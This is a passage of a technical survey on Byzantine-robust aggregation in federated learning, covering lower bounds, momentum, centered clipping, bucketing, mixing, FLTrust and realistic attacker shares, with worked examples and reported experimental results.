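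### A lower bound for rules without memory

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no permutation-invariant training procedure can remove this error. A procedure is permutation invariant if shuffling the participants' labels separately in each round leaves the final model unchanged. A rule that uses only the current updates and treats participants alike has this property.

Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of an honest gradient around the true gradient, and let μ be the curvature of a strongly convex loss $\mathcal{L}$, as in the example above. For any permutation-invariant procedure there is such a loss for which, after t rounds,

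$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(x_t)] - \mathcal{L}(x^*) \;\ge\; C\,\frac{f}{n}\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

where $x^*$ is the best possible parameter and C is a constant that does not depend on t. This holds even if all honest participants draw their data from the same distribution.

The proof describes an honest situation and an attacked one that look the same to the server but have different right answers. With n = 600, f = 60 and σ = μ = 1, it goes like this:

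1. In the honest situation, nobody is Byzantine. Each participant's gradient is x with probability 59/60 and x − 7.75 with probability 1/60. The average gradient is x − 0.129, so the best parameter is 0.129.
2. In the attacked situation, every honest gradient is exactly x, so the best parameter is 0. The Byzantine participants imitate the honest situation: in each round about ten of them send x − 7.75, with the exact number drawn at random from the same distribution, and the rest send x.
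3. They can keep this up because the honest situation almost never produces more than 60 outlying values in one round.
4. In both situations the server receives about 590 copies of x and ten of x − 7.75. The only difference is in who sends the outlying values. In the honest situation everyone does occasionally, and in the attacked situation they always come from the same 60 participants.
5. A permutation-invariant procedure makes no use of this difference, so it produces the same model in both situations. That model is at least 0.065 away from the best parameter in one of them, however long training lasts.

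In general, the outlying value has probability q = f/(6n) and lies $\sigma/\sqrt{q}$ below the others, so the two best parameters are $\sigma\sqrt{q}/\mu$ apart. Squaring this distance and multiplying by μ gives the order of magnitude in the theorem.

The theorem covers Krum, Bulyan, the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean. It also covers some procedures with memory, such as averaging the server's own past aggregates, because they don't use who sent each update. To escape the bound, a procedure has to link a participant's updates across rounds.

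The proof requires the number of Byzantine participants, f, to be at least 4(1 + ln t), which is 32 for 1,000 rounds and 60 for a million. It therefore does not apply to one or two deviant participants in a small group. For a fixed μ, the theorem shows only that the error never vanishes, although Karimireddy and colleagues describe the result as eventual divergence. The error grows without limit only as μ approaches zero.

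The bound cannot be much improved, apart from constants. Tupitsa, Almansoori and colleagues (2023) proved a matching guarantee in *Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities* for rules whose error shrinks with the share of Byzantine participants. When all honest participants have the same data distribution, such a rule, without memory, reduces the parameters' squared distance from the solution to order $(f/n)\,\sigma^2/\mu^2$.

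Larger batches reduce σ² and with it the error, but Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024) calculate in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* that the batch size would have to grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, each participant would have to compute on the order of 100 million gradients.

### One actor with many identities

Procedures that track individual participants can do better only if the Byzantine participants are the same in every round. If a different 60 of the 600 could be Byzantine each round, they could spread the outlying values over everyone, just as those values would be spread if all participants were honest. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that the lower bound would then apply to every procedure, with or without memory. They therefore assume fixed identities and suggest that the operator register all participants in advance, perhaps with some form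 of identification.

In a Sybil attack, one actor enters under many identities. Without a check on registration, the actor can add enough identities to reach the breakdown point of any aggregation rule. The actor can also discard each identity after using it, which leaves the server with no useful history on any offender, even though the Byzantine share may stay small in every round. No aggregation rule solves either problem, so something outside the rule has to limit identities.

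The assumption is much easier to accept for an honest copy that has diverged, because a hospital with unusual patients, for example, is still the same hospital in the next round.

### Momentum kept by each participant

Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy is for each participant to send a running average of its gradients, called momentum, instead of the latest gradient. If participant i computes the gradient $g_{i,t}$ in round t, it sends

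$$m_{i,t} = (1-\beta)\,g_{i,t} + \beta\,m_{i,t-1}, \qquad m_{i,0}=0,$$

and the server applies a robust rule to these vectors. The number β lies between 0 and 1 and controls how far back the average reaches. It covers roughly the last ten gradients for β = 0.9 and the last hundred for β = 0.99.

If the noise is independent from round to round and the parameters change slowly, momentum lowers the variance of an honest participant's update from $\sigma^2$ to about

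$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}.$$

The standard deviation falls to 23 per cent of its former value for β = 0.9 and to 7 per cent for β = 0.99. A constant shift keeps its full size because the weights in the average add up to 1. A shift of one original standard deviation, which most honest participants would exceed now and then, therefore equals 4.4 or 14 of the reduced standard deviations.

In the seven-participant example, if β = 0.9 shrinks every honest deviation from the mean to 23 per cent of its original size, the honest updates range only from 0.931 to 1.08. The table gives the error of each rule when both Byzantine participants send 0.7, as in the earlier example, and when they adapt by sending the lowest honest value, 0.931.

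| Rule | No momentum, both send 0.7 | Momentum, both send 0.7 | Momentum, both send 0.931 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0.020 |
| Median | 0.100 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Trimmed mean, t = 2 | 0.133 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 5 | 0.200 | 0.000 | 0.046 |
| Krum | 0.300 | 0.023 | 0.069 |

Momentum does not help the plain mean against an unchanged attack, because the mean still includes the deviant values. The robust rules improve because momentum brings the honest values close enough together for 0.7 to stand out. Byzantine participants who adapt can still do some damage, but much less than without momentum.

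Momentum also makes it possible to tell the two situations in the proof apart. With β = 0.99, every participant in the honest situation sends about x − 0.13, give or take 0.07. In the attacked situation, 540 participants send exactly x, whatever the other 60 do.

For smooth losses, convex or not, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the squared length of the true gradient, averaged over T rounds, is at most of order

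$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{f}{n}\right)},$$

which goes to zero as T grows. With 100 participants, ten of them Byzantine, the expression in brackets is 0.11 instead of 0.01, so the same bound takes about eleven times as many rounds as without Byzantine participants.

The guarantee requires the rule's squared error to be at most $c\,(f/n)\,\rho^2$, where c is a constant and $\rho^2$ bounds the average squared distance between two honest updates. The median, the geometric median and Krum do not meet this condition by themselves, because their error does not go to zero as f/n does. The guarantee also requires 1 − β to shrink roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so longer training must average gradients over more rounds. The older gradients were computed on earlier versions of the model, so the theorem requires small steps to keep them relevant.

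The proof does not extend automatically to other kinds of training. Tupitsa and colleagues studied min-max problems, such as training generative adversarial networks, in which one set of parameters is adjusted to lower a quantity and another to raise it. They could prove only that training with participant momentum gets within some distance of the solution, and that distance depends on the batch size. Momentum still improved accuracy in their experiments.

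A long memory is a disadvantage when participants change sides, for example because of an intermittent fault. A participant that recovers keeps sending an average that includes its own bad gradients. Dorfman and colleagues show that changes of identity in about $\sqrt{T}$ of $T$ rounds, or 100 of 10,000, can be enough to defeat participant momentum. In an experiment on handwritten digits, they made eight of 17 participants Byzantine and drew a new set of eight every K rounds. With a trimmed mean, training with β = 0.99 failed at K = 100, while β = 0.9 still worked well at K = 20. This fits the memory lengths, which are about 100 rounds for β = 0.99 and ten for β = 0.9.

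Their alternative replaces memory with occasional large batches. In each round, the server draws a number J, which equals j with probability $2^{-j}$. Participants compute gradients on batches of 1, $2^{J-1}$ and $2^J$ examples, and the server applies a robust rule to each batch size, which gives the aggregates $A_0$, $A_{J-1}$ and $A_J$. It then uses

$$A_0 + 2^J\,(A_J - A_{J-1}),$$

or just $A_0$ if $2^J$ exceeds the number of rounds. The factor $2^J$ cancels the probability of drawing J, so on average the differences add up to the aggregate for the largest permitted batch. Over 10,000 rounds, that batch has 8,192 examples, but a participant computes only about 13 gradients per round on average. With an additional check for aggregates that differ too much, the method provably tolerates about $\sqrt{T}$ rounds with identity changes. The proof assumes that all participants have the same data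 distribution and that gradient noise never exceeds a known limit.

### Centered clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues also proposed an aggregation rule that meets their condition on the error. Centered clipping shortens updates as norm clipping does, but it measures their length from a reference point near the honest updates instead of from zero. With reference point $c$ and radius τ, the server computes

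$$c_{\text{new}} = c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(v_i-c)\,\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\|v_i-c\|}\right).$$

One round goes as follows:

1. The server takes the previous round's aggregate as c.
2. It computes each update's deviation from c and shortens any deviation longer than τ to length τ.
3. It averages the deviations and adds the result to c. It may repeat the last two steps from the new point, though once is the default.

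As with norm clipping, each participant's influence is limited. Here, each can shift the result by at most τ/n from the reference point. In the seven-participant example, suppose the previous aggregate was 0.95 and τ is 0.4. If both Byzantine participants send −10, the result is 0.87, compared with 0.29 for norm clipping with a bound of 1.5. The computation takes about as many operations as averaging and does not compare participants with one another.

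The proof covers Byzantine shares of up to 10 per cent. After l repetitions, the expected squared error is at most

$$3\left(9.7\,\frac{f}{n}\right)^{l} E_0 + 4000\,\frac{f}{n}\,\rho^2,$$

where $E_0$ is the expected squared error of the starting point. At a Byzantine share of 1 per cent, each repetition reduces the first term by a factor of ten, but at 10 per cent it does so by only 3 per cent. The second term then allows an error of 20ρ, or twenty times the typical distance between honest updates. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimise these constants. They also proved that no rule can avoid an error of order $(f/n)\,\rho^2$, so the form of the bound is right even if the factor of 4,000 is far too large.

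Karimireddy and colleagues ran experiments on CIFAR-10 with 25 participants, of whom five were Byzantine, or eleven for the reversed updates of Xie and colleagues. Both shares exceed what the proof for centered clipping covers. Without momentum, every robust rule, including centered clipping, lost considerable accuracy to the small-shift attack. The lower bound suggests this result, because the previous aggregate does not record who sent what. Participant momentum generally improved all five rules they tested. Centered clipping with momentum did best in almost every case and came very close to the accuracy of training without an attack. The tests measured ordinary accuracy, and Karimireddy and colleagues treat backdoors as a separate, open problem.

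### Attacks aimed at the reference point

The attacks in those experiments predated centered clipping. Özfatura and colleagues argue that it performed well partly because the attacks stayed close to the current honest mean, while the server measured distance from the previous aggregate. Participants can work out the previous aggregate from the change in the shared model and the step size. Clipping limits only the length of a deviation, not its direction. Byzantine updates near the reference point therefore pass unchanged, and the next round's reference point includes the error they caused. Momentum makes the honest updates change slowly, which helps such errors keep a consistent direction.

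They designed an attack around these weaknesses and tested it with five Byzantine participants among 25. They report that accuracy under centered clipping, with β = 0.99 and evenly divided data, fell by nearly 35 per cent on CIFAR-10 and by 40 per cent on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. It fell by 5 to 7 per cent on a simpler dataset of clothing images. The attack also worked against the trimmed mean and the geometric median. In some settings, the Byzantine updates were closer in direction to the previous aggregate than the honest ones were, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 compared with 0.2, so a filter that looked for unusual directions would have picked out the honest participants.

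Results also proved sensitive to the choice of radius. In tests without momentum, Karimireddy and colleagues had found little difference in accuracy between radii from 0.1 to 1,000. But Özfatura and colleagues found that a radius of 0.1 with momentum β = 0.99 prevented convergence on unevenly divided data, even when no participant was Byzantine.

The proposed repair makes the reference point unpredictable. The server sorts participants into clusters by how closely their updates align with the previous aggregate, then forms random groups that mix the clusters. It clips the group averages one after another, moving the reference point each time. With β = 0.9, this brought accuracy close to its level without an attack. The defence weakens when Byzantine participants end up in several clusters, since some groups may then contain more than one of them.

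### When only some participants take part

The guarantee for momentum assumes that everyone takes part in every round, whereas federated averaging usually samples participants. Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, consider 25 participants, five of them Byzantine, where every participant has a 10% chance of taking part in a given round. The Byzantine participants outnumber the honest ones in about one round in 13. In those rounds, a rule that receives only the current round's updates has no protection, however little noise the updates contain.

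Otsuka and colleagues have the server store the last momentum of every participant and aggregate all n vectors in every round, so the Byzantine share stays at a fifth. The server or the participant updates the stored vectors by

$$m_i \leftarrow \begin{cases}(1-\alpha p)\,m_i+\alpha g_i & \text{if participant } i \text{ takes part,}\\ (1-\alpha p)\,m_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

On average this is ordinary momentum with 1 − β = αp. Shrinking every stored vector by the same factor, including those of absent participants, avoids extra noise that would grow with the size of the stored momentum.

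Otsuka and colleagues prove that training converges up to a remaining error caused by differences between honest participants' data. As p falls, this error does not grow, but convergence slows because the main term depends on pT instead of T. The theorem also limits the Byzantine share, sometimes severely. In a noiseless example they give, the share must be below 1/(600(1 − p)), or about one in 540 at p = 0.1. The limit is looser when α is small. They consider the condition mild and point to experiments in which the method worked with a Byzantine share of one in five.

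In those experiments, which used centered clipping, the method had the highest final accuracy in most settings, but it did poorly with some other aggregation rules. On handwritten digits, Otsuka and colleagues plot the accuracy of ordinary training, with and without momentum, only up to the first round with a Byzantine majority, so the curves do not show whether training could have recovered. They did not test attacks designed to exploit the stored vectors.

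*Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (2023) instead clips the change in participants' gradients from one round to the next, so that even a Byzantine majority can do only limited damage in a round. According to Otsuka and colleagues, its guarantee requires large batches or gradients over all of a participant's data. A variant with participant momentum has no proof. In their tests, it was mostly stable but less accurate than stored momentum, and it sometimes failed badly on uneven data.

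Storing momentum suits a group of hospitals better than a population of phones. For 500,000 participants and a million parameters, the stored vectors take about two terabytes, and the server has to read each participant's vector separately, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents. If 200 of them take part in each round, each one returns about once in 2,500 rounds. By then its stored momentum comes from a much older model, and a phone that takes part only once has no earlier gradients to average.

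## Proofs about honest participants whose updates differ

Momentum works because sampling noise changes from round to round and mostly cancels out when averaged. A hospital with unusual patients sends an update that differs from the others in much the same way every round, so averaging does not remove the difference. Byzantine participants can hide among such differences however long training runs.

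### Measuring the differences

Suppose each honest participant i computes its gradient $g_i$ over all its data, so there is no sampling noise, and let $\bar g$ be the mean of the n − f honest gradients. Many earlier proofs assume that the average squared distance of the $g_i$ from $\bar g$ is at most a constant G² at every parameter setting.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust Distributed Learning* that even least-squares regression can violate this assumption. In their example, two honest participants train a model with one parameter, w. The first participant's gradient is w, and the second's is 0 because its loss does not depend on w. The variance of the two gradients is w²/4, which is 25 at w = 10 and 2,500 at w = 100, so no fixed G² can bound it for every w.

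They therefore use a looser condition, (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity, which was already common in research on federated learning without Byzantine participants:

$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\|g_i-\bar g\|^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\|\bar g\|^2 \quad\text{for all parameters } w.$$

Under this condition, the honest gradients may differ by at most a fixed amount, G², plus B² times the squared length of the average gradient. The regression example meets it with G = 0 and B = 1, because the average gradient is w/2 and its square is exactly w²/4.

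At the best parameters for the honest group, the average gradient is zero, so G² must cover any disagreement that remains. It can be zero if a single model fits everyone's data perfectly. B measures how fast the disagreement grows away from that point, which depends on how differently the participants' losses curve. For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues prove that the condition holds with B² = 2L/μ − 1, where L is the largest curvature of any participant's loss and μ is the smallest curvature of the average loss. If L is ten times μ, B² = 19, although a smaller B may also work.

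### A lower breakdown point

Under this condition, Allouah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error unless

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

The familiar limit of one half applies only when B is 0.

| B | Breakdown point | Most Byzantine participants among 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 49 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 33 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 16 |
| 3 | 1/11 | 9 |

Below the breakdown point, some error remains however long training lasts. For any algorithm, there are losses that satisfy the condition and for which the final loss exceeds the minimum by at least

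$$\frac{f\,G^2}{8\mu\,\bigl(n-(2+B^2)f\bigr)}.$$

With ten participants, B = 1 and G² = μ = 1, this floor is 1/56 (about 0.018) for one Byzantine participant, 0.063 for two and 0.375 for three. Going from one to three multiplies the floor by 21, compared with six if B = 0. With B = 1, four Byzantine participants exceed the breakdown point, and the error can then be arbitrarily large.

### Two groups that could both be honest

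Like the argument with the two trios, the proof constructs two scenarios that look the same to the server but have different honest participants. Three participants are enough to show how this works for B = 1. Their gradients are

$$2(w-z), \qquad 0, \qquad 2w,$$

where z is any number, and one of the three participants is Byzantine.

1. Suppose the first two are honest. Their average gradient is w − z, so the best parameter is z. Each gradient differs from the average by w − z, so the variance equals the squared average, as B = 1 allows.
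2. Suppose instead that the last two are honest. Their average gradient is w, so the best parameter is 0, and the variance again equals the squared average.
3. The server receives the same three gradients in both scenarios, so it must give the same answer. That answer is at least z/2 away from the best parameter in one of them.
4. Nothing limits z, so nothing limits the error.

This is possible because the middle participant's gradient of 0 is compatible with either neighbour, so it does not show which of them is honest. With more participants, f have the gradient 2(w − z), another f have 2w, and the remaining n − 2f have 0. In either scenario, the variance of the honest gradients is (n − 2f)/f times their squared average. The condition allows this if B² is at least (n − 2f)/f, or equivalently, if f/n is at least 1/(2 + B²).

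Below the breakdown point, the participants in the middle need some gradient of their own to satisfy the condition, which limits how far apart the two answers can be. In the example with ten participants, three of them Byzantine, the construction gives three participants the loss (w − 2.02)², four the loss w²/8 and three the loss w². If the first seven are honest, the best parameter is 1.73. If the last seven are honest, it is 0. No algorithm can do better than returning the midpoint, 0.87, where the loss in both scenarios is above the minimum by 0.375, the floor in the formula.

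More computation would not help the server, because the argument holds even if the server knows every participant's entire loss function. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same ambiguity in networks without a server. It treats the geometric median of every group of n − f participants as a possible right answer and measures how far an algorithm's output can be from the true one. In the seven-participant example with both Byzantine updates at 0.7, there are 21 groups of five, and their medians range from 0.7 to 1.0. The true honest median is 1.0, the top of that range.

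### Agreement as the only standard

A robust rule can only compare updates with each other and can't check whether they are correct, so in effect its standard is agreement with the majority. If most copies drift in the same direction, the rule keeps the drift and treats updates that differ from it as outliers.

For example, the seven participants might be hospitals, five of which use the same faulty scanner. The fault adds 3 to their updates, which become 3.7, 3.9, 4.0, 4.05 and 4.35. The other two hospitals have working scanners and both send 1.0, the correct value. The median and Krum return 3.9, and the trimmed mean with t = 2 returns 3.87. The plain mean returns 3.14, which is closer to the correct value because it includes the two correct updates.

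This does not contradict the guarantees. The five hospitals follow the protocol, so they count as honest, and the theorems guarantee only that the aggregate will be close to the honest mean. If the five count as Byzantine, they are a majority and no theorem applies. A single strongly diverged copy therefore cannot dominate a robust aggregate, but copies that diverge in the same way can, and the rule then suppresses the copies that have not diverged.

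*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) measured the effect of majority preference on handwritten-digit recognition. In one experiment, all 20 participants were honest and some digits were much rarer than others. In another, five of 25 participants were Byzantine and copied the updates of one honest participant. The table gives test accuracy when participants had similar data and when they had different data.

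| Rule | All honest, similar data | All honest, different data | Copying, similar data | Copying, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 98.8% | 98.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 90.4% | 37.3% |
| Median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 92.9% | 78.9% |
| Centered clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 93.2% | 91.5% |

When participants held different data and none was an attacker, models trained with the median, the geometric median or Krum learned only about the two or three most common digits. Larger batches cannot correct this when the data differ.

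Copying is hard to defend against because the copies are identical to a genuine update, so the server cannot tell them from the original. With five copies, one participant's data count six times, which does little harm when everyone's data are similar. Centered clipping performed well in both experiments, probably because it shortens deviations but still includes every participant in the average. Later attacks on its reference point show that it has other weaknesses.

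### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed making the updates more alike before applying a robust rule. Their method, bucketing, works as follows in each round:

1. The server shuffles the updates at random.
2. It divides them into buckets of s updates each. The last bucket may be smaller.
3. It averages the updates in each bucket.
4. It applies a robust rule, such as the median, to the bucket averages.

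This is essentially the grouping that Aramoon and colleagues used against backdoors, and it makes the inputs less varied in the same way. A participant with rare data also lands in a different bucket each round and shares its influence with the others in it, so the aggregation rule is less likely to ignore the same participant every time.

Bucketing, like grouping, raises the contaminated share of the inputs, which limits the bucket size. With 25 participants, five of them Byzantine, buckets of two give 13 averages, of which at most five are contaminated. Buckets of three give nine averages, and a majority of them, five, could be contaminated. In the seven-participant example, even buckets of two are too large, because they give four averages and the two Byzantine participants can contaminate half of them.

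Karimireddy and colleagues prove that with a suitable bucket size, the expected squared error of Krum and the geometric median shrinks in proportion to f/n. Neither rule has this property without bucketing. The result holds when the Byzantine share is below a quarter for Krum and below a half for the geometric median. Their bound for the coordinate-wise median has an extra factor of d, which they suspect comes from how they measure variance.

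They also prove that training can reach the exact optimum despite Byzantine participants if a single model fits all the honest data and the Byzantine share is small enough. This is the case G = 0, in which the floor disappears. Very large models may come close to this case, since they can often fit all their training data.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Bucketing relies on chance, and an unlucky shuffle may spread the Byzantine updates over more buckets than another would. Nearest-neighbour mixing, which Allouah and colleagues introduced in *Fixing by Mixing*, involves no randomness:

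1. For each update, the server finds the n − f updates closest to it, counting the update itself.
2. It replaces the update with the average of these n − f updates.
3. It applies a robust rule to the n mixed updates.

In the seven-participant example, mixing replaces each update with the average of the five updates nearest to it, counting itself. If both Byzantine participants send 10, the five nearest to each honest update are the five honest updates, so every mixed honest update equals the honest mean, 1.0. The two mixed Byzantine updates are 4.68, and every rule in the table below excludes them. If the Byzantine participants send 0.7, their updates are among the nearest neighbours of honest updates, and mixing helps less.

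| Rule | Both send 10, no mixing | Both send 10, with mixing | Both send 0.7, no mixing | Both send 0.7, with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Median | 1.05 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.87 |
| Trimmed mean, t = 2 | 1.133 | 1.0 | 0.867 | 0.847 |

Against the closer updates, mixing brings Krum nearer to the honest mean but moves the other two rules slightly farther away. The theorem leaves room for this. If a rule has the robustness coefficient κ, mixing gives it a coefficient of at most

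$$\frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa+1).$$

For the median with n = 100 participants, this lowers the bound from 4.1 to 0.41 when one participant is Byzantine (f = 1), but raises it from 5.1 to 5.4 when ten are. The bound improves only up to f = 9.

The experiments in *Fixing by Mixing* show larger benefits than the theorem suggests. Allouah and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with 17 participants whose data differed extremely. Four of the participants were Byzantine. They tested five attacks, including small shifts, reversed updates and copying. The table gives each method's lowest accuracy across the five attacks. Without Byzantine participants, accuracy was 98.0 per cent.

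| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

These figures somewhat overstate performance, because they are the highest accuracies reached at any point in training. Against small shifts, mixing lowered the geometric median's accuracy from 92.0 to 81.3 per cent. An operator who does not know which attack to expect would still prefer mixing here. It takes about as much computation as Krum, since it also requires the distances between all pairs of updates.

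### How close the repaired rules come to the limit

The breakdown point of 1/(2 + B²) is a limit for every algorithm, but the existing rules have guarantees only for much smaller Byzantine shares. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues prove that gradient descent with a rule of coefficient κ converges if κB² is below 1. For strongly convex losses, the remaining error is then at most

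$$\frac{\kappa\,G^2}{2\mu\,(1-\kappa B^2)}.$$

The guaranteed convergence speed is also multiplied by 1 − κB². If κ is 0.5 and B is 1, training may take twice as many rounds. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm could avoid this slowdown.

A rule with the smallest possible coefficient, f/(n − 2f), would work up to the breakdown point, but nobody has found one. With 100 participants and B = 1, the limit is 33 Byzantine participants. With the coefficients proved in *Fixing by Mixing*, the guarantee covers up to 11 for the trimmed mean, two for the median with mixing, and none for the median alone, whose proven coefficient is always above 4. These coefficients are upper bounds, so better proofs might raise the numbers.

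In experiments, the rules did better than one would expect from these numbers. Allouah and colleagues tested least-squares regression with seven honest and three Byzantine participants, using mixing followed by the trimmed mean. They made the honest data as different as possible by giving each honest participant a single, distinct data point. Training converged under all four attacks they tried, though more slowly than without Byzantine participants. The older condition with a fixed G² cannot explain this success, because least-squares regression generally violates it. The newer condition covers such problems, but three Byzantine participants in ten are below the breakdown point only if B² is less than 4/3. Success against four attacks also does not show that the rule would withstand all others.

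A second experiment used ten honest participants, each with images of only one digit, and between one and nine Byzantine participants that reversed the sign of their gradients. Mixing combined with any of four robust rules failed once more than a quarter of the participants were Byzantine (three Byzantine participants made up 23 per cent of the group, and four made up 29 per cent). Allouah and colleagues attribute the failure to the lower breakdown point, which would be one quarter if B² were 2. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not confirm it, because they could only estimate B roughly and the rules may have failed at a share that a better algorithm could tolerate.

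They also compared the error their theory predicts with the error they measured in least-squares regression with 20 honest participants. Both errors grew similarly as they added Byzantine participants. But when more than a quarter of participants were Byzantine, the predicted error was larger than the untrained model's error, so the bound was uninformative.

### Sampling participants and training locally

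These results assume that every participant sends one gradient in every round. In federated averaging, the server samples participants, who each take several local steps before sending an update. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) studies how these two differences affect the guarantee.

If the server samples one participant per round and a tenth of them are Byzantine, the chance of drawing only honest ones for 100 rounds is about one in 38,000. With larger samples, the server needs a number f′ that the Byzantine participants in a sample of n′ will almost never exceed. Allouah and colleagues prove that they stay within f′ in all T rounds with probability at least p if f′/n′ lies between f/n and one half, and

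$$n' \ge \frac{\ln\bigl(T/(1-p)\bigr)}{D(f'/n',\, f/n)}, \qquad D(a,b)=a\ln\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

The quantity D measures how unlikely a sample with Byzantine share a is when the true share is b. If the server samples everyone, the condition is unnecessary. The table gives the smallest f′ that satisfies the formula for a large population with a Byzantine share of 10 per cent, 1,000 rounds and p = 0.99.

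| Participants per round (n′) | Byzantine participants to allow for (f′) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12 | 48% |
| 100 | 27 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 149 | 15% |

A server that samples 25 participants must therefore use a rule that tolerates almost half of them being Byzantine, although only a tenth of the population is. Increasing the sample size helps a lot at first, then less and less, because the share the rule must tolerate can never fall below 10 per cent. Ordinary federated averaging has no such threshold, because its sampling error keeps shrinking at the usual rate.

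The effect of local steps depends on what makes the honest updates differ. If each participant takes K local steps, the error that remains after long training is of order

$$\frac{f'}{n'}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+G^2\right),$$

where σ² is the variance of the sampling noise and G² is again the fixed limit on lasting differences, here with B = 0. An update from K steps is roughly an average of K gradients, so it contains less noise. If σ² is 9 and G² is 1, the sum in brackets is 10 for one local step, 1.9 for ten and 1.09 for a hundred. Further steps gain almost nothing, because they do not reduce G².

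This favourable result for local steps depends on keeping the step sizes small. With larger steps, each copy moves farther towards the best model for its own data, and the honest updates differ more. An earlier analysis by Data and Diggavi gave a bound that grows in proportion to K.

### A trusted dataset at the server

The two-scenario argument works because the server sees only the participants' messages. Allouah and colleagues note in *Fixing by Mixing* that an honest participant in a network without a server can compare other updates with its own, but a server has no update of its own that it can rely on. Karimireddy and colleagues mention that earlier methods handled differing data when the server held the entire training set, as it might when a company distributes its own data over rented machines. In federated learning, the server normally doesn't have the training set.

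Cao, Fang and colleagues (2021) proposed a compromise in *FLTrust*. The server collects a small, clean "root dataset", typically of about a hundred examples, and uses it to judge the participants' updates. In each round:

1. The server trains the current model on the root dataset, which gives it an update of its own, $v_0$.
2. It gives each participant a trust score, $a_i$, which is the cosine of the angle between $v_i$ and $v_0$, or zero if the cosine is negative.
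3. It rescales every update to the length of $v_0$.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

In formulas,

$$F = \frac{1}{\sum_j a_j}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,\frac{\|v_0\|}{\|v_i\|}\,v_i, \qquad a_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\langle v_i,v_0\rangle}{\|v_i\|\,\|v_0\|}\right).$$

Because of the rescaling, no participant gains influence by sending a long update, and the aggregate is never longer than $v_0$. The trust scores do not depend on how many participants agree with each other. If five of seven participants send updates that point away from $v_0$, all five get a score of zero and the other two determine the result. The convergence proof therefore holds for any number of Byzantine participants.

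A shared drift in a direction that the root data do not cover can still affect the aggregate. For example, suppose a model has two parameters and the server update is (1, 0). Two participants send (1, 0), and five share a drift and send (1, 1). The median returns (1, 1), which keeps the whole drift. FLTrust gives each of the five drifted updates a score of 0.71 and returns an aggregate of about (0.81, 0.45), which reduces the drift by about half.

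With a single parameter, rescaling makes every update with the same sign as $v_0$ equal to $v_0$, and every other update gets no weight. In the seven-participant example, the result would therefore be the server's own update, whatever the honest participants had learned.

FLTrust assumes that the server is reliable and that the root dataset is untampered and represents the task well. Its convergence proof strengthens the last assumption by requiring the root data and all participants' data to come from the same distribution. When data differ, the choice of root examples determines whose updates count. Suppose a hospital treating a rare disease sends the update (0, 1) because its patients' data are informative only about the second parameter. If the root dataset contains no such patients and the server's update $v_0$ is (1, 0), the hospital's trust score is zero, however accurate its update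 is.

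## Benchmarks and simulations of deployed federated learning

Most of the experiments that wrecked a model's overall accuracy made between a fifth and a half of the participants Byzantine. Later studies examined whether a deployed system would ever face such a share, and how the aggregation rules compare when one team runs them all on the same data. Some of these studies covered populations of phones, and others covered groups as small as four hospitals.

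### Very large populations

In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued that the shares of malicious participants usually assumed in research are unrealistic for phones. Google's keyboard app, which uses federated learning to predict the next word, has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25 per cent of them would control 250 million devices. The researchers put the realistic maximum at 0.1 per cent for an attacker who can only corrupt the training data on a device, and at 0.01 per cent for one who controls the software and can send any update.

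These figures come from surveys and discussions among practitioners, not from counts of compromised devices. The argument for them is mainly about cost. To send arbitrary updates, an attacker must buy phones and disable their protections, rent a large botnet, or compromise a popular app, and then keep the malicious code working as the app changes. At about $25 per phone, buying 0.01 per cent of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million. Someone with such access could earn more from bank fraud or ransomware, and an insider who compromised a double-digit percentage of devices could probably take over the server as well.

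Shejwalkar and colleagues then simulated such populations, with handwritten characters split among 34,000 participants, CIFAR-10 among 1,000 and shopping records among 5,000. Each round used 25 or 50 participants. Some attackers trained on large amounts of mislabelled data. Others trained the model to make more errors and scaled up the resulting update as far as the aggregation rule allowed. The table gives the accuracies they report for plain averaging.

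| Task | No attack | Corrupted data, 0.1% of participants | Arbitrary updates, 0.01% of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

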